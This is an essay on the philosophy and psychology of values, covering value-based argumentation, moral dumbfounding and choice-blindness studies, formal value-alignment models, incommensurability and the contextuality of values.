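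An attack fails only when the audience ranks the value promoted by the argument under attack above the value promoted by the attacking argument. If both arguments promote the same value, the attack succeeds. To find out what an audience should accept, one removes the failed attacks, accepts every argument that nothing still attacks, discards whatever those arguments defeat, and repeats the last two steps until no arguments are left. Bench-Capon proves that this gives exactly one answer for each ranking, provided that no group of arguments promoting the same value attack one another in a circle. The method requires the audience to have a ranking of values already, and how people arrive at one is a separate problem.

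### Hal takes Carla's insulin

Bench-Capon tests the rule on a case that the legal philosophers Jules Coleman and George Christie had debated. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. Before he falls into a coma he hurries to the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. She is out, so he goes in and uses some of hers. Four arguments bear on what he did:

- Necessity: Hal may use someone else's property to save his life. This promotes life.
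- Ownership: it is wrong to infringe Carla's property rights. This promotes property and attacks necessity.
- Compensation: if Hal pays Carla back, he has not infringed her rights. This promotes property and attacks ownership.
- Poverty: Hal could take the insulin even if he were too poor to pay, because nobody should die of being poor, so he has no duty to pay. This promotes life and attacks compensation.

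An audience that ranks life above property accepts the argument from poverty, because nothing attacks it. That argument defeats compensation, which leaves nothing to defeat ownership, so the audience also accepts that Hal has infringed Carla's rights. But ownership cannot defeat necessity, because necessity promotes a value the audience ranks higher. Hal may therefore take the insulin and need not pay, which was Christie's view.

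If the audience ranks property above life, poverty does not defeat compensation. Compensation then defeats ownership, since both promote property, and nothing is left to defeat necessity. Hal may take the insulin but has to pay for it, as Coleman thought. The two audiences agree that he may take it but disagree about payment. Bench-Capon calls an argument "objectively acceptable" if it survives under every ranking and "subjectively acceptable" if it survives only under some.

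That agreement is fragile, because someone might object that Hal is endangering Carla's life by taking insulin she will need herself. This objection also promotes life, and it attacks the argument from necessity. The only reply so far is that Carla can replace the insulin if Hal compensates her.

| Arguments in the debate | Life ranked above property | Property ranked above life |
|---|---|---|
| The four above | Hal may take it and need not pay | Hal may take it but must pay |
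| Add the danger to Carla's life | Hal may not take it | Hal may take it but must pay |
| Add the fact that Carla has plenty | Hal may take it and need not pay | Hal may take it but must pay |

The middle row is odd because the audience that cares most about life is the one that forbids Hal to save his own. It has already rejected compensation, so it has no answer to the danger. The fact added in the last row removes the problem. Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience must rank highest, because people can choose what to care about but not what is true.

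An "objectively acceptable" argument survives every ranking of the values in the model, against the objections someone thought to include, but it may still be wrong. The same limit applies when the audience is a court. In *Pierson v. Post*, a New York case of 1805, Post was hunting a fox with hounds when Pierson killed it and carried it off. The majority found for Pierson because Post had never possessed the fox, and requiring possession keeps the law clear. The minority wanted to encourage the useful work of hunting vermin. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest that a decision like this is justified because a properly appointed court should reflect the prevailing values of its society. By that standard, a court in a society that prized racial purity could justify a ruling for Karl.

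In *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon come closer to separating what is right from what an audience will accept. They return to Hal but distinguish his life from Carla's, and his money from hers. A selfish Hal ranks both his life and his money above Carla's life. An impartial ranking ranks the two lives equally and above anyone's money.

Suppose Hal has no money. If Carla has some, she can buy more insulin, and the impartial ranking supports his taking hers. If she has none, she will die if he takes it, and only a ranking that puts Hal's life above Carla's supports doing so. But Hal can't tell whether she has money. To refuse the insulin in both cases, he would have to rank Carla's money above his own life, which Atkinson and Bench-Capon think is too much to ask of anyone. They conclude that if Carla turns out to be penniless, taking the insulin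 is morally excusable but not morally correct. If Hal does have money, he should take the insulin and pay, because refusing to pay could mean putting his money before her life.

Here a value justifies an act only under an impartial ranking. This is a real moral test that many audiences would fail, but it would not rule out every wrong view. The philosopher R. M. Hare, whose account of moral reasoning Atkinson and Bench-Capon follow, worried about fanatics who would apply their ideal even to themselves. If Karl sincerely agreed that landlords should turn him away too if he were ever part of a mixed-race couple, he would be impartial and still wrong.

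### Values cited after the fact

People may offer a good justification that did not motivate them. Kristiansen and Zanna looked for signs of this in 1988 by asking university students for their views on abortion on demand and on allowing nuclear weapons in Canada. The students ranked Rokeach's 18 terminal values by importance in their own lives and then by relevance to each issue.

Students on opposite sides agreed a good deal about which values were relevant. Supporters and opponents of nuclear weapons, for example, both ranked a world at peace as most relevant. But, as the value justification hypothesis predicts, supporters thought national security more relevant than opponents did, and students who favoured abortion on demand thought freedom more relevant than those who opposed it. These differences remained after Kristiansen and Zanna controlled for how important each value was to the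 student.

Kristiansen and Zanna acknowledge that the same differences could appear if the students had reasoned honestly. Someone who believes that nuclear weapons deter attacks will naturally think that security is relevant to the weapons, and may support them for that reason. The effect appeared only among students who do little to adjust their behaviour to the people around them, and other research had found that such people's attitudes depend more on their values than other people's do.

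A 1991 study by Dickinson more clearly separates the values that influence a judgement from those used to justify it. Students recommended wage changes for seven jobs and then justified their recommendations in writing. Those who recommended fairer pay tended to rank equality higher, so their values seem to have affected their judgement. But the values students cited had little to do with their own rankings and came mostly from the public debate about wages.

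People also use values to justify how they treat other groups. In 1990 Kristiansen compared gay men with lesbians who were active mainly in the women's movement. The two groups ranked the 18 values very similarly, but these women saw no similarity between their own values and those of gay men. The differences they perceived accounted for 36% of the variation in their attitudes towards gay men. In a 1989 study in Israel, Naomi Struch and Schwartz found that people who perceived more conflict with an ultra-Orthodox group were more aggressive towards it, and that a belief that the group held different values largely accounted for this link. Struch and Schwartz suggested that this belief helps people to justify their hostility. Neither study establishes whether the dislike or the perceived difference in values came first, since people could also dislike a group because they are mistaken about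 its values.

### Running out of reasons

Haidt's main illustration of "moral dumbfounding", in which people keep a moral judgement after losing their reasons for it, is the story of Julie and Mark, siblings who sleep together once. In a study that Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy wrote in 2000 but never published, 20% of participants said at first that the siblings had done nothing wrong. The figure rose only to 32% after the experimenter argued against the reasons the others gave.

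Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, doubted that people had run out of reasons. Haidt stipulated that the siblings came to no harm, but readers may not believe it, and someone who expects harm has an ordinary reason to object. Royzman and colleagues identified 14 people who had no supporting reasons left, and only 3 of them still disapproved (quoted in the lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding*). Fourteen people are too few to estimate how common such disapproval is, but the result suggests that it is much rarer than the original figures imply.

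Other evidence is more favourable to Haidt. The same notes describe an experiment in which people judged such cases while doing a distracting mental task. The distraction left more of them dumbfounded but didn't change their judgements or make them easier to persuade. If they had been reaching their judgements by conscious reasoning on the spot, the distraction should have affected those too. But they could still have reasoned their way to a general view about incest years earlier.

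Uhlmann and Zhu found that whether people can give reasons also depends on what they are asked. Participants often struggled to say why a harmless but offensive act was wrong, but had significantly less trouble explaining why they thought badly of the person who did it. Some people who seem to have no reasons for condemning an act may instead have reasons for condemning the person.

### Arguing for the opposite view

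In choice blindness experiments, researchers do not have to guess what people believed, because they have it in writing. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate, from 1 to 9, how far they agreed with 12 moral statements. About half rated general principles, and the rest rated statements on current issues, such as whether the state should monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism.

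The questionnaire used a magic trick to reverse the meaning of some statements after participants had rated them. When participants folded the first page over the back of the clipboard, a patch of glue pulled off a slip of paper carrying those statements, exposing the reversed versions beside the participants' own ratings. Someone who had strongly agreed that e-mail surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The researchers asked each person to read out and explain three answers, two of which they had reversed.

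Participants noticed only 47% of the reversed answers, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong, and 69% of them missed at least one reversal. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations. Based on the raters' unanimous judgements, 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

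People held some of these views strongly. The reversals that participants missed had moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points, and people missed almost a third of the reversals even when they had originally chosen 1 or 9. Those who described themselves as having strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the reversals, though politically active people did seem to notice more of them on the current issues. One of the general principles, that protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare, was itself a ranking of values, and people accepted its reversal about as readily as the others.

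When participants defended a reversed answer, their reasons could not have been the ones behind their original answer. So people can sincerely explain a choice they never made, which is a good reason to distrust such explanations as evidence of what caused a choice. But this doesn't show that people usually invent their reasons. When Hall and colleagues left an answer unchanged, participants mostly argued for the view they had marked, as they would if they remembered why they held it.

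The results are also a problem for Haidt's social intuitionist model. Hall and colleagues point out that if moral judgements came from strong gut feelings, the reversed statements should have felt wrong. Many participants instead seem to have read their supposed opinion, found arguments for it and been persuaded by them. If so, explicit argument plays a larger role than the model gives it, though not a more reliable one.

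### Why the cause doesn't settle the matter

None of these experiments tested whether the participants' reasons were good. Suppose one person originally supports e-mail surveillance, falls for the trick, and argues that surveillance would stop people from speaking freely. Another has opposed surveillance for twenty years for the same reason. The argument is equally strong in both cases. Assessing it requires finding out whether surveillance deters people from speaking and how much that matters, and neither person's psychology will help answer those questions.

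Evidence about what causes people to hold a view affects how far to trust their confidence in it. If a person can argue fluently for either side within ten minutes, their fluency is no sign that they have found the better argument. An audience that agrees with them may be no more reliable, since its members could be doing the same thing. The fact that many people sincerely cite a value is therefore weaker evidence that it is a good reason, though it may still be one.

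Excuses depend more than justifications do on what someone was actually thinking. Suppose Hal took Carla's insulin because he disliked her and only later mentioned that his life was at stake. If she had plenty, he was still entitled to take it. If she had none to spare and couldn't afford more, his best defence would be that he had acted to save his life and had reason to hope that she could replace the insulin. He would have much less of an excuse if he never gave this a thought.

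## Whether values can rank states of the world

An audience's conclusion about Hal depended on how it ranked values such as life and property. On this account, each value by itself also ranks states of the world. Noriega and colleagues derive goals from these rankings, using only the order of the states and not how far apart they are. An earlier model that Noriega co-wrote includes distances and ways of aggregating across values and across people.

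### A number for every change

Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, describe the world as a set of states, a set of actions, and the transitions by which actions turn one state into another. If Marta has €500 and receives her €2,000 salary, the world moves to a state in which she has €2,500.

For each person and each value, the model assigns a number to every pair of states:

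*Prf*<sup>α</sup><sub>*v*</sub>(*s*, *s'*)

A number between −1 and 1 measures how much person α prefers state *s'* to state *s* with respect to value *v*. A positive number means that *s'* is better, a negative number that it is worse, and 0 that the two are equally good. The number should depend only on facts that bear on the value. For equality between men and women, these might include whether both get the same pay and parental leave, but not whether engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000.

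People have several values and live in groups, so Sierra and colleagues also combine these numbers, most simply by averaging them. If a change scores 0.6 for security and −0.2 for privacy, a person with these two values has an overall preference of 0.2 for it. The group's preference is then the average of its members' preferences.

Norms matter because they change where actions lead. Under a 20% income tax, the same salary would take Marta to €2,100 instead of €2,500. To measure how well a norm fits a value, Sierra and colleagues consider the paths the world could follow under that norm, score every step, and take the average:

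alignment = (sum of *Prf* over every step of every path) ÷ (total number of steps)

A positive result means the norm tends to lead to states that are better by that value. The basic version treats all steps as equally likely. Most worlds have too many paths to list, so Sierra and colleagues sample some at random and stop each after a fixed number of steps.

### Equality in a taxed game

The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the model. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gains 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gains 9 and the other gets nothing. They play repeatedly, and the state (*x*, *y*) records what each has gained so far.

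Sierra and colleagues compare three tax rules. One has no tax. An incremental tax takes 3 from a gain of 6 and 5 from a gain of 9, but nothing from a gain of 3. A fixed tax takes a third of every gain. The value is equality, which they first measure by the relative gap between the players:

*I*(*x*, *y*) = |*x* − *y*| ÷ max(*x*, *y*), with *Prf*(*s*, *s'*) = *I*(*s*) − *I*(*s'*)

Suppose both players cooperate once, and then one of them defects while the other cooperates again.

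| Tax rule | After both cooperate | After one defects | New relative gap | Score for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (6, 6) | (15, 6) | 9/15 | −0.60 |
| Incremental | (3, 3) | (7, 3) | 4/7 | −0.57 |
| One third | (4, 4) | (10, 4) | 6/10 | −0.60 |

The defection increases inequality between the players under every rule, but slightly less under the incremental tax. The one-third tax doesn't change this increase because it shrinks both players' gains in the same proportion. The measure doesn't account for the players' final combined total, which is 21 without tax and 10 under the incremental tax. The example leaves out anything the tax might pay for.

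Sierra and colleagues sampled 20,000 sequences of ten games. When one player always made the same move and the other chose at random, the order was the same as in the table, with the incremental tax ahead and the other two rules tied. They found no difference between the three rules when both players chose at random. That is surprising for this measure, because two random players are rarely level after ten games, and the incremental tax should still narrow the gap a little.

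They also give three other formulas for what someone might mean by equality. The share of a player's new total that comes from the latest game is *g*(*x*) = (*x'* − *x*) ÷ *x'*. The next table shows the scores for the same defection from the defector's point of view, where *x* is the defector's total.

| What the person prefers | Formula | No tax | Incremental | One third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More equality | *I*(*s*) − *I*(*s'*) | −0.60 | −0.57 | −0.60 |
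| More equality, if my own gain is no lower | (1 − *I*(*s'*)) × *g*(*x*) | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| More for me, if equality is no lower | ½(*g*(*x*) − *g*(*y*)) | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| More for me, regardless of equality | *g*(*x*) | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

Three of the four formulas score the defection as an improvement. The middle two don't quite match their descriptions, since they give a positive score to a change that makes the players less equal. The last is self-interest, and it gives the same numbers as the first with the signs reversed, so the incremental tax goes from best to worst.

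In the simulations, the tax rules usually scored the same under the two middle formulas, though the incremental tax scored higher when the other player always defected. Under the last formula, having no tax always ranked first or tied for first. So two people who both say they value equality could rank the same states in opposite orders. A ranking needs a particular measure of equality, and in a real design someone has to choose it.

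### What happens along the way

With the relative-gap measure, the scores along a path mostly cancel out. Over two steps, for example,

(*I*(*s*<sub>0</sub>) − *I*(*s*<sub>1</sub>)) + (*I*(*s*<sub>1</sub>) − *I*(*s*<sub>2</sub>)) = *I*(*s*<sub>0</sub>) − *I*(*s*<sub>2</sub>)

The middle state cancels out, as do all the intermediate states on longer paths, so the total depends only on where the path starts and ends. Suppose the players are at (6, 6) and there is no tax. If they cooperate twice more, they reach (18, 18), and both steps score 0. If one defects and the other takes revenge in the next game, they move to (15, 6) and then to (15, 15). These steps score −0.60 and 0.60, so the total is again 0.

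This happens with any value, not just equality, that gives each state a score and takes the preference between two states to be the difference between their scores. The self-interest formula doesn't work this way. It depends on the path, but for a reason unrelated to how anyone behaved. A player who goes from 6 to 15 in one game scores 0.60, whereas getting there in three gains of 3 scores 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or 0.78.

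An average of changes also leaves out how good the starting state was. Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, adapt the model to a self-driving car that can be safe, unsafe or in an accident. A norm of always driving slowly keeps the car safe and scores 0 for safety, because nothing changes. A norm of driving fast when it is safe scores about −0.22. But a car that started in an accident and stayed there would also score 0. The scores can therefore be used to compare norms from the same starting point, but they don't show how well a value is satisfied overall.

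### Promises and rights

If the two players had promised to cooperate throughout, one player's betrayal and the other's revenge would have broken both promises, yet the measure would treat them like two rounds of cooperation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem with adding up rewards step by step, a common method in AI. The sum can reflect a desire to keep promises only if each state's description includes the relevant history.

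Designers can include that history by adding "has broken a promise" to the description of a state, or by having each value rank whole sequences of states and actions, as *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. A kept promise can then rank above a broken one even if everyone ends up with the same amount of money.

Philosophers call the general form of this reply consequentialising. They start with a moral theory that isn't about outcomes and look for a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes James Dreier's recipe, which is to build whatever is relevant about an action, according to the theory, into the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a world in which someone breaks one is to that extent worse. Douglas Portmore argues in *Consequentializing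 moral theories* (2007) that any plausible theory can be rewritten this way.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* shows that the recipe needs an addition. Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking one of his own. Two broken promises are worse than one, so under a ranking that everyone shares, Abe should break his promise, but the common-sense view is that he should keep it. The usual solution is to give Abe his own ranking, in which his broken promise counts for more than other people's. Sierra and colleagues can allow for this because every preference in their model belongs to a particular person.

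Brown shows that no single ranking can reproduce some familiar theories. He considers choices between finitely many possible worlds and proves that a theory always selects the best worlds on one complete ranking exactly when it meets three conditions:

- Which options are right doesn't depend on who is choosing.
- Every choice includes at least one right option.
- If *x* is right and *y* is wrong in one choice, *y* is never right in another choice that also includes *x*.

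The common-sense judgment about Abe breaks the first condition, and so does Robert Nozick's view that people must not violate someone's rights even to prevent more violations by others. Giving each person a separate ranking avoids the problem, but Brown replies that there is then no single good that everyone should maximise. Howard disagrees in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, arguing that such restrictions are consistent with a value that is the same for everyone.

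A theory of absolute rights can break the second condition, because sometimes every option violates somebody's rights. A complete ranking of a finite set always has at least one option at the top, so it permits at least that option. Some philosophers suggest a circular ranking, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so that every option has a better one, but such a ranking doesn't put the options in order.

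Brown's example for the third condition is a theory on which an act is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative. Suppose three worlds contain 100, 80 and 120 units of well-being. The threshold is 96, so choosing the world with 100 is right and choosing the one with 80 is wrong. If a world with 60 units replaces the one with 120, the threshold falls to 80, and choosing either the world with 100 or the one with 80 is right. No fixed ranking can place the world with 100 above the one with 80 before the replacement and level with it afterwards. Sen's polite guest raises a similar problem.

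Even where consequentialising works, it may get the order of explanation wrong. One method ranks the outcomes of permitted acts above the outcomes of forbidden ones. Anyone who uses it has to know which acts are right before ranking anything, so the ranking can't be their criterion of rightness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Seth Lazar, who accepts such a ranking as a way to apply decision theory when outcomes are uncertain. Portmore goes further and argues that Abe's special responsibility for his own promises gives him an independent reason to prefer the outcome in which he keeps them. W. D. Ross's older view, that a broken promise is bad because breaking it is wrong, seems more natural. Abe would have no special reason to prefer keeping his promise if he didn't owe something to the person he made it to.

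Ranking whole histories also makes the claim harder to test. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A reasonable explanation is that the person likes apples more, but a ranking of histories that puts exactly that sequence of purchases at the top would also fit.

Absolute rules are also difficult for the model by Sierra and colleagues. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* explains that an absolute ban on lying translates roughly into an infinite penalty for each of one's own lies. The model's scale stops at −1, so enough small improvements will outweigh any lie.

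### Freedom or security

Another objection is that values may not rank some states against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to one that offers material security but no political freedom. That person might reasonably be unable to say that either option is better.

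This doesn't make the two options equally good. If they were, a small improvement to one, such as an extra €50 a month in the secure country, should make it the better option, but it hardly would. Joseph Raz and other philosophers have used this small-improvement argument to show that two options can be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some philosophers also use "incommensurable" in a weaker sense, for options that people can rank without being able to say how much better one is. For example, oatmeal may be clearly better than cereal without being better by any particular amount. Even this weaker sense is a problem for scores between −1 and 1. The stronger sense is a problem for rankings, because if two states each have a number, either one number is higher or they are equal.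 Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that their approach eventually commits them to values that share a common measure.

In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) accepts the small-improvement argument but argues that such options can still be compared. A country with no political freedom that is barely more secure than the democratic one is clearly worse than it. Tiny improvements in security could bring that country up to the level of the secure country in the original example. Chang argues that no single tiny improvement could turn comparable options into incomparable ones, so the original options must be comparable. Since neither is better and they aren't equal, they must stand in a fourth relation, which Chang calls being "on a par".

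In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that this resembles an old puzzle about heaps of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. If "comparable" is vague in the same way, many tiny steps could take the countries from comparable to incomparable without any single step making the difference. John Broome thinks that vagueness explains hard comparisons more generally, and that it leaves no room for incommensurability. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* casts doubt on Broome's argument and offers a formal model that allows both vagueness and incommensurability.

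Whichever of these views is right, anyone building a ranking has a problem, because none of them gives each country one exact number. Replacing the number with a range, such as "between 4 and 7", may not help. Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* offers a proof that ranges cannot represent options that are on a par.

Experiments can test whether people's preferences have gaps, but they can't show whether values do. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) reports research by Amos Tversky and colleagues on options that differed on two criteria. Of 104 people who chose directly between two options, 48% picked the first. Another 170 people adjusted one feature until the options seemed equally good, and their answers implied that only 12% preferred the first. People with a settled ranking should give the same answer either way. But the difference doesn't prove that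 their preferences had gaps, since the two tasks might have drawn attention to different features.

People seem more consistent about ordinary purchases. In Gerasimou's *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (2021), 138 people could choose one or more items from each of 50 menus of consumer goods, and most came close to following a single ranking with some ties. Choices under uncertainty look less orderly. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) found both gaps and circular preferences in the same data, and no standard theory of such choices allows for both. A complete ranking may therefore describe people's choices between snacks quite well but not their choices between freedom and security.

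### When values conflict

Nearly all values conflict under Noriega and colleagues' definition, because they order some pair of states differently, but most of these conflicts never affect a decision. *On Conforming and Conflicting Values* (Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues, 2019) instead defines conflict for a particular action in a particular state. Someone who values both frugality and quality faces a conflict when choosing between a flimsy plastic table for $100 and a sturdy wooden one for $200. If the shop halves the price of the wooden table, buying it serves both values.

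Chhogyal and colleagues call two values inherently conflicting if every action that promotes one works against the other. They give a free market and a regulated economy as an example. Under their definitions, no value can have two different inherent opposites. Two values that always moved in the opposite direction from a third would always move together, so Chhogyal and colleagues would treat them as a single value. That seems hasty, because people could have different reasons for caring about two things that always rise and fall together.

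Once values do conflict, someone has to combine them, and the order of combination can change the result. Suppose Marta and her brother are considering the water-saving shower head. She thinks it is good for sustainability but less comfortable. He likes the softer spray but thinks that making a new shower head wastes more than it saves. They score the change like this:

| | Sustainability | Comfort |
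|---|---|---|
| Marta | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Her brother | −0.4 | 0.8 |

If they average across both values and people, the result is 0.2 in either order. But suppose they are cautious about values and judge a change by its worst score. If they first take each person's worst score, both people get −0.4, and the average is −0.4, so they keep the old shower head. If they first average the two people's scores for each value, sustainability and comfort both get 0.2. The worst score is then 0.2, so they buy the new one.

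Sierra and colleagues note that the order of aggregation usually matters when people combine their values in different ways. For instance, if Marta cares only about sustainability and her brother only about comfort, and each scores a change at 0.8, they both want it. Averaging their scores for each value first would hide this agreement, because it would include scores for values that one of them doesn't care about. Barez and Torr likewise warn that choosing between a utilitarian and an egalitarian way of combining preferences can greatly affect the result. None of the values being combined determines which method is right.

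Even a harmless-looking principle goes wrong when people's rankings have gaps. The philosopher Hedden examines the principle that one option is better overall if it is better for someone and not worse for anyone else. Suppose Marta, her brother and her son could each live in a free country, a secure country, or the same secure country with an extra €50 a month. For all three of them, the extra money makes the secure country better, but the free country is on a par with the secure one, with or without the money.

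| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | Secure, plus €50 | Secure | Free |
| Her brother | Free | Secure, plus €50 | Secure |
| Her son | Secure | Free | Secure, plus €50 |

Plan A is better than Plan B for Marta and not worse for the other two, so the principle ranks A above B. It also ranks B above C because B is better for her brother, and C above A because C is better for her son, which makes the ranking circular. Hedden concludes that the principle is false and that a safer version requires the better option to be at least as good for everyone else. That version does not rank the three plans.

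### The reasons behind a ranking

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more broadly that preferences represent values poorly. A preference records only that one thing ranks above another. Words such as "honest" and "helpful" convey much more because they describe conduct as well as evaluate it. To judge whether someone helped another person, one has to work out what the recipient was trying to do and whether the action contributed to it. A ranking of helpful acts contains the results of these judgements but not how to make them, so it gives little guidance in new kinds of cases.

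*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that preference orderings don't show why people have those preferences, and that they mix values with other influences, such as addiction. The problem may be common in AI research. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and reports that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences instead.

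This is a strong objection to defining values as preferences, as Sierra and colleagues do, but it does not show that values can't produce preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people first evaluate the options by each relevant value, then commensurate the values by working out how to trade them off in this context, and finally decide. The result of the second step may be incomplete. Someone thinking about emigrating could rank the countries by freedom and again by security, and still have no overall ranking when they have to decide.

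Under this proposal, values still serve as criteria for comparing options, but the comparisons need not produce one complete ranking. The proposal also explains how people can change their overall preferences without changing their values, since they may trade off the same two values differently on another occasion.

### What a partial ranking can do

Later formal models still make the stronger assumption. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), each value gives a complete ranking, with ties allowed, and each person has a function that combines these rankings into an overall one. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that such a model may not match how people reason, but proposes that it can represent their conclusions precisely enough for artificial agents to use.

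In *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024) give each value a threshold and accept any option that meets all of them. For example, someone who cares a lot about taste rejects bad coffee, while someone who doesn't will drink good or bad coffee. In effect, this is a ranking with only two levels, acceptable and unacceptable. It avoids trading values off against each other, but it gives no way to choose between two acceptable options and little help when nothing is acceptable.

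A weaker version of the account's claim survives these objections. A person's value, interpreted in a particular way, can rank some states above others, provided that their descriptions include any relevant history. Even a single value may leave some pairs of states unranked. For example, one company might pay men and women equally but give them unequal parental leave, while another does the reverse, and someone who values equality may be unable to say which company is better.

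Partial rankings can still rule out some results. Someone who values both equality and the players' total wealth might compare (3, 3), (6, 6) and (15, 6) as possible results of the game. The relative-gap score is the same for (3, 3) and (6, 6), but the players have more at (6, 6), so this person can reject (3, 3) without deciding which value matters more. The result (6, 6) is more equal than (15, 6), but its total is 9 lower. To choose between them, the person has to decide how much inequality is worth accepting for the extra 9, which neither ranking determines.

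## Whether values hold across situations or change with them

People may strike such a balance differently from one occasion to the next. A mother might accept a large gap between the winnings of two gamblers but not between the presents she gives her two children. Schwartz holds that values transcend specific situations, while Noriega and colleagues call them contextual. Her example seems to fit both descriptions, since she cares about equality in both cases but judges them differently.

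"Contextual" can mean at least four things. Take Inés, a teacher who values honesty:

- Its meaning may vary. In court, honesty requires her to tell the whole truth, but at a dinner party she may only have to avoid lying.
- Its priority may vary. She may put honesty above kindness when she marks exams, and kindness above honesty when a pupil's father has just died.
- Her attention to it may vary. She may think about honesty when she fills in a tax return but not when she tells a funny story about her holiday.
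- Its direction may vary. Honesty usually counts in favour of answering a question truthfully, but if a violent man asks where one of her pupils lives, it may give her no reason to answer.

Stable values are compatible with changes in attention, and also with changes in meaning if something connects the different interpretations. If honesty could mean anything, it would be empty to say that Inés had held the same value all her life.

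The two descriptions really conflict over priority. If people's order of values changed with every situation, knowing someone's general order would be of little use. Knowing Inés's general order would be more useful if she departed from it only now and then. If the direction of honesty changed between situations, she could still hold it dear, but she would find it harder to use as a criterion, because a more honest act would sometimes be no better in any respect.

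### Typical and untypical examples

Before people can apply a value, they have to see that a situation involves it. Maio, Hahn and colleagues (2009) point out in *Applying the Value of Equality Unequally* that this is harder than it seems. Someone listening to two speakers may notice that they differ in height and in how much applause they get. Only the difference in applause is likely to raise a question about equality, and the listener still has to decide whether the better speaker deserved more applause.

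They suspected that recent examples affect this step. In their first experiment, 90 psychology students in Cardiff spent seven minutes listing reasons. One group listed reasons why equality matters when choosing between a man and a woman for a senior job, a typical example of the value. Another did the same for a right-handed and a left-handed candidate, an untypical example. The third listed reasons why they liked their favourite drink. Everyone then rated how important equality was to them, so all three groups had the value in mind.

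In what seemed to be a separate study, the students divided points between their own team and another team. They had a reason to be unfair, because their starting score in a later quiz would depend on what members gave to their team. Maio and colleagues measured favouritism by subtracting the other team's points from those given to the student's own team, so 0 meant equal treatment and the maximum was 72. Three further experiments replaced the lists of reasons with short stories about job interviews.

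| Typical and untypical examples | Participants | Favouritism after typical example | After untypical example | After neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons about women; left-handers | 90 | 34.3 | 53.6 | 54.9 |
| Stories about women; left-handers | 60 | 13.4 | 30.4 | 43.4 |
| Stories about a Black applicant; an applicant with an eye patch | 60 | 27.0 | 51.9 | 53.2 |
| Stories about a Black applicant; a left-hander | 77 | 22.6 | 35.6 | Not tested |

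The typical example reduced favouritism every time, although the points task had nothing to do with women, Black applicants or left-handers. The example did not make equality more important to people. In the first experiment, for example, the three groups rated the importance of equality at 5.8, 5.6 and 5.5 out of 7. Students from the same university also considered all these forms of discrimination unacceptable, so the groups were not applying different principles.

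In the last experiment, people reported what they had been trying to do when they divided the points. Those who had read the typical story reported a weaker wish to favour themselves and their team (4.7 out of 10, against 6.2), and this difference statistically accounted for the whole effect on their choices. Maio and colleagues conclude that a typical example makes people readier to see a new situation as one that calls for equality. People then apply the value more, though its importance to them does not change.

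People reported their goals after dividing the points, so some may have inferred their goals from how they divided them. The experiments were also small, most participants were women, and the effect in the last one was only just statistically significant. Still, the same result appeared four times with different stories, which casts doubt on predicting behaviour from importance ratings alone. Within each group, people who rated equality higher did not generally divide the points more equally, but nearly everyone rated it highly, so a correlation would have been hard to detect.

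### The same values in different countries

If typical examples matter this much, people who share a value may act differently because they grew up with different examples of it. Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, mention that people in Turkey value equality about as much as other Europeans do but endorse gender equality less. In most European countries, people who care more about equality in general also care more about gender equality, but in Turkey the relation was slightly negative.

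To look for differences between countries, researchers asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which a value mattered. Each person answered for four of the 23 Schwartz values studied. Some answers differed widely by country. Among those asked about protecting the environment, 62% of Brazilians but only 3% of Indians mentioned throwing rubbish in a bin. For creativity, 57% of the British and 6% of the Indians mentioned making art.

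Those were the only two differences of 50 percentage points or more. Answers varied so much within each country that few national patterns emerged. At least half of respondents gave the same example only seven times in Brazil, seven times in the United Kingdom and never in India. The answers from India were short and often unclear, perhaps because the students had to write in English, so they are weak evidence about how Indians understand these values.

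The second study is more informative about whether the values themselves were the same. Hanel and colleagues showed examples from the first study, and some new ones, to 677 people in Brazil and the United Kingdom and asked which of six values each example promoted. They counted an example as matched only if people chose the original value significantly more often than any other answer. The Brazilians matched 94 of 138 examples and the British 110 of 137. British respondents matched 37 of the 56 examples that came mainly from Brazil, and Brazilian respondents matched 34 of the 46 that came mainly from the United Kingdom.

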